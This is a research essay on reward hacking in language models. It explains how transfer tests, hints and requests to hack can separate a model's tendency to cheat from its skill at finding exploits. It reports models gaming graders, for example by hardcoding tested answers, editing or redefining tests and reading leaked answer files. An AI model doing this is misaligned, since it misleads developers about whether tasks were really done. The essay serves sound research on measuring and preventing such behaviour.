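# Separating the tendency to reward hack from the ability to find exploits in transfer tests

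## What a higher hack rate on unseen tasks can mean

Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task the score stands for. Most current work on it concerns large language models. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace it to how developers train these models. Nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good, so training relies on a simpler stand-in, such as a learned rating or a set of automatic checks. Training then pushes the model towards whatever the stand-in rewards, including some work the developers would reject if they looked at it.

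Programming offers the plainest cases. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that reports whether a number is prime, and checks the result with three tests: the function must answer yes for 7, no for 8 and yes for 11. An honest program looks for divisors. A hacked program contains the three tested numbers, the three expected answers and nothing else. Both pass, and the test results look identical, but the hacked program is useless for 13. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of computer tasks with checks that an agent can get round, has a category for code that passes the tests and implements no real logic, with 2,243 entries. (The agents in that dataset had instructions to look for such ways round, so the count does not show how often models do this unasked.)

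It can be hard to tell a hack from an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing tests so that they contradict the task. In one example, the task is to write a prime checker, but the test requires that 7 not be prime. No correct program can pass, so every pass is a hack. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set built this way from real software repairs.

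Frontier models also cheat in formal evaluations. In June 2026 METR (2026), which measures what new AI models can do, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had run in its standard agent software. METR estimated that the longest software task the model completes half the time was about 11 hours long if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours long if it counted as success.

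### How a transfer test works

A model that hacks one set of tasks may have picked up a single trick that works there. Researchers therefore want to know whether the behaviour carries over to tasks that the model has never met, and they find out with a transfer test. The test needs a supply of exploitable environments. An environment is a task together with its scoring, and it is exploitable if at least one exploit works in it, an exploit being a particular way of getting the score without doing the task. The procedure is then simple:

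1. Split the environments into a training set and a held-out set. The held-out environments play no part in training.
2. Run the starting model on the held-out environments and record its hack rate, the share of attempts that end in a successful reward hack.
3. Train the model on the training set.
4. Run the trained model on the held-out environments, with the same prompts, and compare the two hack rates.

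The strictness of a transfer test depends on how the tasks are split. EleutherAI's project report *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. A model that had only learned to repeat the practised exploits would not hack more on the other 13 kinds, but it might hack much more on a held-out set of new problems with the old exploits.

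The comparison also needs a good reference model. Training on coding tasks may improve a model's general coding as well as its hacking, and a comparison with the starting model includes both effects. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a better control, a second model trained in the same environment after the researchers had patched all the loopholes. That model gets similar coding practice but no reward for hacks. Any remaining difference comes from the loopholes, but it could still be a difference in exploit skill, because only one of the two models has practised exploits.

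Hack rates from separate studies are rarely comparable because researchers count different things. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts any run whose logs show an exploit, including attempts to disrupt the grader that earn no credit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) plants exploits in text games and counts a whole series of games as hacked if the model uses one of them even once. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) divides the number of hacks on held-out coding tasks by the number of programs that pass the visible tests. It leaves out failures because, if the denominator included all attempts, a model too weak to pass any test would have a hack rate of zero and look honest. However, this rate can fall when a model solves more tasks honestly but hacks exactly as often as before. For example, a model with 10 hacks and 30 honest solutions in 100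 attempts has a rate of 25%. If it later solves 70 honestly and still hacks 10, the rate falls to 12.5%.

Step 3 can use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to tasks, so it can show the model an exploit that it would never have found. In reinforcement learning, the model gets tasks without answers and makes many attempts at them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. This can strengthen an exploit only after the model has come across it in one of its own attempts.

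Khalifa and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can edit both its solution file and the test file. Of eight off-the-shelf models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not on about 15,600 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then hacked in 80 to 90% of attempts at the peak, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero. The hacked examples might have taught the models a trick they did not know, or made a trick they already knew seem like a normal way to answer.

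Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a specific method along with a tendency to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, almost always disabled the check, whereas a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle into one it could solve. This is loose evidence, because the two models differ in size as well as in training.

### Two explanations of a rise

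Suppose the hack rate on held-out environments rises from 5% to 30% after training (invented figures). To hack successfully, the model must notice the flaw, choose to use it and make the exploit work, so the hack rate is in effect the product of the probabilities of these three steps. An increase in any one of them could explain the rise.

A higher hack rate on unseen tasks can mean that training increased the model's propensity to hack, which is how likely it is to use an exploit that it knows about and can carry out. In that case, the starting model could already have hacked many of the held-out tasks but mostly attempted them honestly. The higher rate could also mean that training increased the model's capability to discover or execute exploits. Discovery capability is how well a model can notice or work out that an exploit exists, and execution capability is how well it can make a known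 exploit work. In that case, the starting model was at least as willing to hack as the trained one, but it missed the flaws or failed to exploit them.

One way to distinguish the explanations is to point out the exploit to both models without asking them to use it. If training changed only propensity, the starting model already had this information, so its hack rate should stay near 5% and the trained model's near 30%. If training improved discovery, the starting model now has the information it lacked, and its rate should climb towards 30%. If training improved execution, the gap between the models should remain, because the starting model would try the exploit and fail. A second test is to ask both models outright to hack. This should remove most of the difference in willingness, so a gap that closes suggests the models differed in propensity, while one that remains suggests they differ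 in skill.

Testing a model on a new kind of loophole also helps separate propensity from skill, though less cleanly. A model with a greater propensity to hack should use whatever flaws it can find, and these should be flaws that the starting model could also have found if asked. A model with greater skill at finding exploits should improve most on flaws that resemble the ones it practised, and it may exploit some that the starting model misses even when told to search. But skill can also generalise broadly. Khalifa and colleagues observe that their models hacked unfamiliar coding tasks by a different method from the one they had practised, and infer that a disposition had generalised. Their observation rules out the copying of a single trick, but not the possibility that the models had become better at spotting weak tests.

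Real training may well change both the tendency to hack and the ability to find exploits. The two are not independent, since a model that is more inclined to hack will probably spend more effort looking for flaws and so find more of them. Still, the tendency can change a lot while the ability stays fixed. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same impossible tasks under looser and stricter instructions, and its cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and report faulty tests. Its knowledge of exploits was the same throughout. METR likewise cautions that the prompts in its agent software and the wording of its tasks can influence the cheating rates it observes.

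The ability to find exploits can grow without training on exploitable tasks, because a model that gets better at reading code also gets better at reading the code that grades it. In the impossible software-repair tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science and mathematics benchmarks, separates how often models hack from how often their hacks succeed. Weaker models hacked more often when they could not solve a problem cleanly (a correlation of −0.86 between accuracy and hacking when stuck), but stronger models' hacks more often ended in an answer that the benchmark counted as correct. A general gain in ability could therefore make a model's hacks more successful while the model hacks less often.

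Greater general ability also lowers the hack rate, because a model that can solve the task has less need for a shortcut. Roth and colleagues made their games harder in five steps and saw hack rates rise with difficulty for most models and games. *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking in long coding projects by the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, reports smaller gaps for stronger models. Because greater ability can raise or lower the hack rate, a flat rate doesn't prove that a model's ability and tendency to hack are unchanged.

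Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models shows that a difference in hack rates alone leaves the cause unclear. The models share their architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training was mostly supervised, used exploits in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. Thaman rightly calls this strong evidence that hacking is associated with reinforcement learning. But all of the models' training after pretraining differed, and Thaman lists as an open question whether reinforcement learning causes the hacking or merely accompanies other changes, such as greater capability.

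### Why the difference matters for prevention

Developers can train against cheating, for instance by lowering the reward whenever a detector catches a hack, or they can close the loopholes. The choice depends on which explanation is correct. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that it was doing both, by fixing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour and by expanding its alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend.

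Training a model not to cheat acts on its tendency to hack and may leave its knowledge of exploits intact. When Khalifa and colleagues increased a penalty for hacks in one model's reinforcement learning, its hack rate fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set of held-out coding problems and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. If a model's hack rate rose because it got better at finding exploits, such a penalty may lower the rate without removing the skill. The model would then be more dangerous than its hack rate suggests, since a different prompt or later training could make it willing to hack again. Changing the prompt alone moved GPT-5's hack rate between 1% and 92%.

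Closing a loophole stops models from exploiting it, whatever their propensity or capability to hack. Thaman describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 found and copied a file of precomputed answers that the grader had left accessible. With the file gone, the same model solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, simple measures of this kind cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, with no loss of task success. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also lost some of their honest performance. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance but stopped only the hacks that involved editing the tests.

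This remedy protects only the environment that someone has repaired. A model with a higher propensity to hack will still exploit the next loophole it recognises, and a more capable model will recognise loopholes that its developers have missed. Anthropic says that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance, which fits greater capability, though its statement doesn't separate willingness from skill. If the hack rate rose because of propensity, a developer with limited time has more reason to change the model, since it will keep exploiting whatever loopholes the patches miss. If the rate rose because of capability, the developer has more reason to search harder for flaws in the environments, ideally with a model at least as good at finding them as the one in training.

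## The hack rate as a product of finding, choosing and succeeding

To choose between these remedies, a developer needs to know how much of the rise each cause produced. The three steps of a deliberate hack come in a fixed order, so the chain rule of probability gives:

hack rate = P(notice) × P(use, given noticed) × P(success, given used) + P(accidental hack)

P(notice) is the share of attempts in which the model recognises that an exploit exists. It reflects both discovery capability and how hard the model looks. P(use, given noticed) is the share of those attempts in which the model tries the exploit. It measures propensity, but a model may leave a known exploit alone only because it expects to botch it, so exploits that are easy to carry out give the cleanest measure. P(success, given used) reflects execution capability.

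Success also depends on the grader. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts exploit attempts separately from rewards. Across fourteen models, 38 of 2,912 trials contained an attempt, and eight of those 38 earned any reward. The combined rate of noticing and using an exploit was therefore 1.3%, the success rate was about 21%, and the hack rate was 0.27%. Success was low partly because the grader uses its own clean copy of the source code, so tampering never raised a score. Both models in a transfer test need to be tested with the same graders, or the success factor will differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

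*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits hacking into discoverability and exploitability, with no separate factor for willingness. It infers discoverability from how early in training the hacking starts, and exploitability from how far the flawed score climbs afterwards. Hacking began at step 68 for one flaw and at step 478 for another, and the model's ability to produce the rewarded pattern limited how far the hacking could go. Two factors may be enough to describe training, because reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever is rewarded. A held-out environment has no such push, so the model's own willingness matters again.

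The last term of the formula covers attempts that score through a flaw the model never recognised. Roth and colleagues concede that a weak model may trigger one of their planted bugs inadvertently. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) counts a program as a hack only if it contains one of three known exploits, passes the flawed test and fails a stricter one. This criterion removes many accidental hacks, but it also misses any exploit that isn't on the list, which is a serious gap in a transfer test, because such a test is meant to involve unfamiliar exploits. Accidental hacks can also make an increase in deliberate hacking look smaller than it is. If 2% of attempts were accidental hacks both before and after training, a tripling of deliberate hacks from 4% to 12% would look like a rise from 6% to 14%, a factor of only 2.3.

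### A worked example

If a model notices the exploit in 20% of attempts before training, tries to use a noticed exploit 25% of the time and succeeds in 80% of those tries, its hack rate is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 4%, ignoring accidental hacks. The rate rises to 12% if training triples either how often the model notices the exploit or how often it tries to use one it has noticed, so the two cases look the same in an ordinary transfer test.

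A hint about the exploit and a request to hack can separate the tendency to hack from the ability to find exploits. The hack rate is the product of the probabilities that a model finds an exploit, chooses to use it once found, and succeeds. A perfect hint sets the first probability to 1, and a perfect request sets the second to 1.

| | Before training | After, if noticing tripled | After, if use tripled |
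|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing × use × success | 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.80 | 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.80 | 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.80 |
| Ordinary prompt | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| Exploit disclosed | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Asked to hack | 16% | 48% | 16% |
| Disclosed and asked | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The hint raises the starting model's rate in either case, so the evidence is the gap between the starting and the trained model. If noticing rose, the gap closes under the hint, and if use rose, it closes under the request. Better execution would keep the gap open under both. For example, if success rose from 0.80 to 1.00, every rate in the first column would go up by a quarter, including the last, which measures success alone.

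This reading assumes that a hint changes only noticing and a request changes only use, but either assumption can fail. A hint may raise use if it sounds like permission, and a detailed hint raises success by giving away part of the exploit. A request to look for exploits raises noticing because it makes the model search. If the model often refuses the request, the probability of use is well below 1.

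The last row of the table allows a partial check of the assumptions. If they hold, the hack rate under the ordinary prompt equals the rate with the hint times the rate with the request, divided by the rate with both. Here that is 20% × 16% ÷ 80%, or 4%, which matches the ordinary-prompt rate. If the measured rate is far from the predicted one, at least one assumption is wrong.

The prediction can also fail when both manipulations work perfectly, because a model may be most willing to use the flaws that it spots most easily. Suppose half of the environments contain an obvious flaw, which the model notices 35% of the time and uses 40% of the time once it knows of it. The other half contain a subtle flaw, for which these rates are 5% and 10%. On average the model notices 20% of flaws and uses 25% of disclosed ones, as in the table, so the predicted rate is again 4%. The actual rate is 5.8%,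 because the flaws that the model notices unaided are mostly obvious ones, which it is more willing to use. It uses 36% of the flaws it notices unaided, compared with 25% of disclosed ones.

So P(use, given noticed) has two values in this example, 25% when the experimenter tells the model about the exploit and 36% when the model finds it alone. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, makes the same distinction. It measures a model's performance on a step of a task when the model reaches that step on its own, and again after the researchers supply a correct answer to the earlier steps. Transfer tests also need to keep the two values separate, and this matters most for hack rates computed only over attempts that show awareness of the exploit.

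Training, like the instructions given to GPT-5, can change how often a model hacks without changing what it knows about hacking. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model on programming problems with incomplete tests until it hacked in about 40% of attempts, then switched the reward to complete tests. The hack rate fell to 3%. Meanwhile, they repeatedly showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and why. The share on which the model got all three right stayed near 0.73. When the flawed tests came back, the model was hacking steadily again within 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score on these questions is at best a loose stand-in for P(notice), because explaining someone else's cheat is easier than noticing a chance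 to cheat in the middle of a task.

Giving a model a legitimate alternative to cheating can also make it less likely to use the exploits it finds. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) gave eight models programming problems with faulty checkers. Adding a tool for reporting the fault and a written policy against cheating cut the hack rate from 23.6% to 5.3%, while the share of problems solved hardly changed (50.6% and 52.5%). Because the policy named the forbidden exploits, it also gave the models a hint, which on its own should have raised the hack rate. That may have happened with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which hacked more often under the policy alone than with no intervention, although 45 attempts per condition are too few to be sure.

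### Apportioning a rise among several factors

In practice, training rarely changes only one factor. Suppose it doubles the probability of noticing an exploit, from 0.20 to 0.40, and triples the probability of using a noticed exploit, from 0.25 to 0.75, while the success rate stays at 0.80. The hack rate then rises from 4% to 24%, and we have to decide how much of the 20-point increase to attribute to each change.

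If we use the obvious method of changing one factor, recording the new rate and then changing the other, the order determines which factor seems to matter more. Doubling noticing first takes the rate from 4% to 8%, which attributes 4 points of the increase to noticing and the remaining 16 to use. Tripling use first takes the rate from 4% to 12%, which attributes 8 points to use and 12 to noticing. Both calculations are correct.

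Banks have the same problem when they forecast loan losses as a product of exposure, probability of default and loss given default. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, give the example of a sales forecast that uses a price of $2 and a volume of 16 when the true figures are $1 and 10, so it is $22 too high. Price accounts for $16 of the error if the analyst corrects it first, and $10 if the analyst corrects volume first. Mei and Lin recommend averaging each component's share over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory.

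Another approach is to report the joint effect separately. Economists do this in some versions of the Kitagawa and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions, which they use to explain differences between groups or periods, such as wage gaps. In the hacking example, noticing alone adds 4 points, use alone adds 8, and the interaction adds the other 8. Out of 100 attempts, the trained model notices the flaw in 20 where it would have missed it before. It would have tried to exploit 5 of these at the old rate of use, and it tries 15 at the new rate. Of the 10 extra tries, 8 succeed, and these hacks make up the interaction because they required both changes.

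Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, argues against assigning the joint effect to either factor, because it requires both, as instant coffee requires both powder and water. Assigning it to one factor can reverse a conclusion. In Naszodi's data on couples with equal schooling, the estimated effect of changing preferences in Romania between 1977 and 1992 goes from negative to positive if the joint effect is added to it.

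A third way to divide the rise between noticing and use is to take logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. The hack rate rose by a factor of 6, noticing by a factor of 2 and use by a factor of 3. Because ln 6 = ln 2 + ln 3, noticing accounts for ln 2 ÷ ln 6, or 39%, of the rise, and use accounts for 61%.

| Method | Noticing | Use | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change noticing first | 4 | 16 | |
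| Change use first | 12 | 8 | |
| Separate interaction | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Average of the two orders | 8 | 12 | |
| Logarithms | 7.7 | 12.3 | |

(All figures are percentage points of the 20-point rise.)

The logarithmic method fails when a factor starts at zero, as it may if the starting model never noticed an exploit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Mei and Lin replace such zeros with a tiny positive number. The calculation then runs, but it attributes nearly all of the change to the factor that started at zero. Averaging over orders avoids this problem.

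To choose a remedy, a developer needs to know how far the trained model's hack rate would fall if one factor returned to its old value, which none of these shares quite measures. Undoing the change in use would cut the rate from 24% to 8%, and undoing the change in noticing would cut it to 12%. These reductions add up to 28 points, more than the whole rise, because either remedy alone removes the interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

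### Sensitivity and bias in signal detection

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models. A person who reports more faint tones in a hearing test may hear better, or may simply be readier to say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two by including trials with no tone. Each trial gives the observer some evidence, mixed with noise, and the observer says yes when the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion. Two numbers then describe the observer, sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c):

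d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of tone trials on which the observer says yes, the false-alarm rate is the same share for silent trials, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An observer with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of 1 and no bias. A second observer with 84% hits and 50% false alarms also has a d′ of 1, but a c of −0.5, so this observer hears no better and catches more tones only by saying yes more readily.

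In hacking, sensitivity corresponds closely to discovery capability and bias to propensity. *The left inferior frontal gyrus is involved in adjusting response bias* describes bias as a participant's "willingness" to say that the target is present. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that payoffs move the criterion, and rewards for hacking might raise propensity in a similar way. A hack rate reported alone is like a hit rate reported without the false-alarm rate, because it doesn't separate capability from propensity.

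The analogy with signal detection is imperfect. An observer only decides whether a signal is there, while a model that is certain of a flaw still has to decide whether to use it. Gomez's reporting tool recorded models at this point, since 98.7% of the reports came from attempts with no hacking. The observer's answer also needs no execution, whereas an exploit can fail. Finally, hacking experiments seldom have a proper false-alarm rate, which would require counting how often the model tries to exploit environments without a flaw. Even that count would be ambiguous, because a model that can solve a sound task honestly has little reason to try an exploit.

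Signal detection theory also doesn't separate skill from willingness as cleanly as its formulas suggest. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* notes that a shift in the evidence itself could produce the same effect as a shift in the criterion. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination* also warns that changes in sensory processing can move c, so a measured bias may not reflect a choice. Similarly, a gap between two models that persists after a hint is only limited evidence of a difference in propensity, since the trained model may have understood the hint better.

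### Where search effort belongs

A coding agent decides which files to open and how long to study the tests. It therefore controls how much evidence it gets, unlike the observer in a hearing test, who takes whatever evidence arrives. This means P(notice) depends partly on the agent's willingness to look.

Suppose a model finds the flaw in 80% of the attempts in which it looks for one, and never finds it without looking. Before training it looks in 25% of attempts, so it finds the flaw in 20%. After training it looks in 75% and finds the flaw in 60%. The hack rate triples from 4% to 12%, as in the table, but the model is no better at finding flaws when it looks and no more willing to use one it knows about. With a hint, the hack rate is 20% both before and after training, which suggests that discovery improved. When the model is asked to look for flaws and use them, it looks every time and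 the hack rate is 64% both before and after training, which suggests that propensity rose. The two tests contradict each other because the rise came from the model looking more often.

Search effort arguably counts as propensity, because a person who inspects the grader before attempting the task has usually begun to consider a shortcut. In one of Roth and colleagues' word games, a model with only two guesses read the game's source code and then searched the files for hints before guessing at all. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. On that definition, how often a model looks for exploits unprompted is a propensity, and what it finds when told to look is a capability. Training against cheating might well stop a model from looking, which is another reason to count search effort as propensity.

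However, much of this searching is innocent. Good engineers read the tests and the surrounding code before they change anything, and a model that learns to be thorough will find more flaws whether or not it has any interest in cheating. Gomez's models often examined a faulty checker and then reported it. Counting search effort as propensity therefore makes a diligent model look more dishonest. Counting it as capability avoids this and matches what a hint measures, because a hint removes the need for both search and insight. It also suits a developer who wants to know which flaws a deployed model will find, whatever its reasons for looking. The drawback is that a model that has learned to hunt for loopholes in every task would appear only to have become more skilled.

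Studies already use different definitions of hacking without acknowledging it. Roth and colleagues count a model as hacking as soon as it reads a hidden answer file, though they acknowledge that it may open files out of curiosity. Gomez counts only hardcoded answers and edits to the test files, so reading the tests does not count.

Research on visual search supports reporting effort separately. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* stresses that when people decide to give up looking for an object depends on how likely they think it is to be there. Similarly, a model trained in environments full of loopholes may have learned to expect that searching will succeed, which is distinct from both skill and willingness to cheat. Psychologists can also measure the giving-up point directly. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, people who had got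 used to finding targets quickly inspected fewer items before they stopped, and gave up about 25% sooner than a control group. However, effort does not explain every miss. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied people who monitored a moving display without a fixed stopping point, and traced their misses of rare targets to the amount of evidence they needed before responding.

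The equivalent for an agent is a count of the files it opens and the steps it spends on the grader. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repair tasks, does something close to this by sorting suspicious behaviour into three tiers. The lowest includes probing for solution files, mostly without effect on the outcome, the middle covers deliberate strategies for passing the checks, and the top covers strategies that won the reward. Roth and colleagues' data show that models may not search for an exploit even when they have the skill to find it. They placed the answer to a word game in the model's file system, and Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read it in every run when the prompt gave its location. When the file sat among others in the home directory and the prompt didn't mention it, neither model ever read it, though both must have had the skill to list the directory, which would have revealed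 the file. Telling the models where the file was may also have sounded like permission to read it, so the result doesn't settle how willing they were to cheat.

Separate reporting is the best of the three options wherever the logs allow it, because the other two hide a cause that needs its own remedy, such as limiting which files the model can open. However, someone has to decide which steps count as searching, and a model that reads a flawed test printed in its own prompt leaves no record of searching. Two differently worded requests can help in that case. In the example above, asking the model to use any flaw it happens to notice gives 16% before training and 48% after, while asking it to look for flaws as well gives 64% for both. If the gap closes only when the request includes searching, the models differ in how much they look. If the gap remains even then, one of them is better at finding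 or exploiting flaws.

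## Telling the model about the exploit, or asking it to hack

A request to hack is easier to add to a transfer test than a hint because the experimenter can use the same sentence for every task. To write hints, the experimenter has to know each exploit in advance and describe it without seeming to recommend it, which is difficult.

### Requests to hack

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, asked the model to hack in an experiment with 13 kinds of exploit for training and 13 for testing. Its library of coding problems, djinn, has a faulty checker for each of the 26 kinds, plus one secure checker. A program that passes a faulty checker but fails the secure one probably exploits the faulty one. Some exploits are trivial, such as putting a particular string in a comment, and others are fairly hard even for the best open coding models. Every problem description also contains clues, disguised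 as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

The researchers fine-tuned four models, two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, on 371 examples for ten epochs. They then tested the models on the 13 held-out kinds of exploit, with and without an instruction to look for exploits. The smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, was too weak to study further. It missed many kinds of exploit, and its honest programs often failed on unusual inputs. It still often passed problems whose only flaw was thin test coverage, because the tests didn't catch its bugs.

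Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B had these hack rates on the held-out kinds after fine-tuning:

| Model | Asked to look for exploits | Not asked | Not asked ÷ asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% | about 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% | under 0.15 |

GPT-OSS and Qwen hack about equally often when asked to. Without being asked, GPT-OSS hacks at about 70% of that rate and Qwen at less than 15%. EleutherAI concludes that a propensity to hack generalises across coding problems much more readily in the GPT-OSS family than in Qwen 3.

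The ratio in the last column is useful because execution capability affects both rates and roughly cancels, provided the model attempts the same exploits in both conditions. The ratio then measures how often the model notices and uses an exploit on its own, relative to how often it does so on request. This still mixes willingness with search effort, since Qwen may have seen the flaws and left them alone, or may never have looked for them. EleutherAI could have separated these cases with a third condition that told the model about the exploit without asking it to hack. If Qwen's rate had stayed under 5%, it would have been reluctant to hack, and if the rate had jumped, it would not have been looking for exploits.

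A transfer test measures how training changes a model's hack rate. According to EleutherAI, fine-tuning significantly raised the Qwen models' hack rate on held-out exploits only when the prompt asked for hacks, but raised the GPT-OSS models' rate with or without the request. An ordinary transfer test, which never asks for hacks, would have found little change in Qwen, although Qwen had become better at hacking when asked.

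GPT-OSS's results are harder to interpret because its rates of asked and unasked hacking both rose. Greater skill probably contributed to the rise in unasked hacking, but skill alone doesn't produce unasked hacking in every model, since Qwen also got better at hacking on request and its unasked rate stayed low. Either training made GPT-OSS more willing to hack, or it was already willing and lacked only the skill. The ratio of unasked to asked hacking before training would help decide which. If it was already near 0.7, skill explains most of the rise, but if it was much lower, propensity or search effort must have grown.

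These percentages also come from only 13 held-out kinds of exploit. If each kind has the same number of problems, a model that always succeeds at one kind and never at the others has a hack rate of about 8%. GPT-OSS 20B could reach 25% by exploiting about three kinds nearly every time, and its rate on a fourteenth kind might then be very different.

Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. Exceptions included a kind of exploit that EleutherAI calls "mock functionality replacement", which Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to find only after fine-tuning. None of the training examples contained this exploit, so the models may have picked up a more general skill at finding flaws. Alternatively, they may have had the skill all along but used it too rarely for the test to detect. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 55%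 chance of failing thirty times in a row.

Before fine-tuning, EleutherAI tried to produce hacking with reinforcement learning alone, chiefly in the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. The researchers varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were real attempts at the task with bugs that the faulty checker missed. The models learned to hack at a useful pace only when the prompt told them to look for exploits, and EleutherAI judged such prompting too unlike how real coding models are trained to be worth studying.

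The failed runs are evidence about propensity, because training had little to reinforce if Qwen could hack when asked but rarely tried otherwise. EleutherAI has since worked on estimating how likely a model is to produce an exploit while that probability is still low. The researchers also chose not to use Meta's Llama models, which were much worse at finding exploits when prompted to look. That weakness may be why Llama 3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

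#### Success on request as a lower bound

The hack rate when a model is asked to hack is only a lower bound on its ability, because it measures what the model did with one particular prompt. The model may refuse or make a half-hearted attempt because its developers trained it not to cheat, or it may misunderstand what the experimenter counts as an exploit. Different wording, a few worked examples or more attempts might raise the rate, unless the model failed only on exploits beyond its ability.

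Asking the models to hack can give a misleading measure of skill when the starting model and the trained model don't comply equally often. Suppose the starting model hacks in 10% of attempts when asked, and the trained model in 35% (invented figures). Most of that gap could come from compliance. If the starting model declined to look for an exploit in two thirds of its attempts, it succeeded in 30% of the attempts where it did look. If the trained model always looks, the difference in skill is only 30% against 35%. Researchers can check this by reading the attempts and counting refusals separately from failures.

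Researchers can also try several prompts, some of which may not mention hacking, and use the model's highest hack rate across them to estimate its capability. This is still a lower bound, but a tighter one.

### A hint in its simplest form

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces the hint to a single field in the prompt. The model has to output a number, and the hint that an odd number will earn the reward conflicts with the prompt's direct instruction. The gaming rate is the share of attempts in which the model follows the hint. The model reads about the exploit in the prompt, and any language model can output an odd number, so it will almost certainly notice the exploit and succeed if it tries. The gaming rate therefore measures little besides whether the model uses the exploit.

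The experiment compares three versions of OpenAI's o3: two checkpoints saved early and late in reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities, and the released model, which had also gone through safety training. The wording of the instructions strongly affected all the results, but the late checkpoint gamed the task at a consistently higher rate than the other two versions. All three can write an odd number, so a difference in their ability to carry out the exploit can't explain this. The result is some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can raise the propensity to reward hack, at least in this one artificial task.

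The field's name also mattered. The late checkpoint did not exploit the hint when the field had a negative meaning, such as "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the promise of a reward rather than to any conspicuous detail in its prompt. During training, the model increasingly exploited fields with other reward-related names, such as "score" and "grade".

The researchers also wrote the hint in brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. By the end of the capabilities training, the model decoded the message by reasoning alone and acted on it. This is a less clean measure of propensity because decoding takes skill that an earlier checkpoint may lack. It also takes effort, and the late checkpoint was evidently willing to work hard to find out how the environment would score it. Unlike the plain hint, which measures only willingness, the encoded hint also measures search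 effort and discovery capability.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Zhong and colleagues don't point to an exploit in their impossible tasks, but the model can read and edit the tests, which it is told not to modify. It can cheat by breaking that instruction, writing code that recognises the tested inputs, or redefining when two values count as equal. Because no honest solution passes, a model has to cheat to pass however well it programs. This removes one of the ways in which general ability distorts an ordinary hack rate.

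In this design, a model is less certain to notice the chance to cheat, and to succeed if it tries, than in the toy environment. It has to realise that a test contradicts the task, and in a large code repository even cheating takes some work. Zhong and colleagues expected models to cheat more on harder tasks, but models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy. This may be because cheating on the harder ones still required understanding the code.

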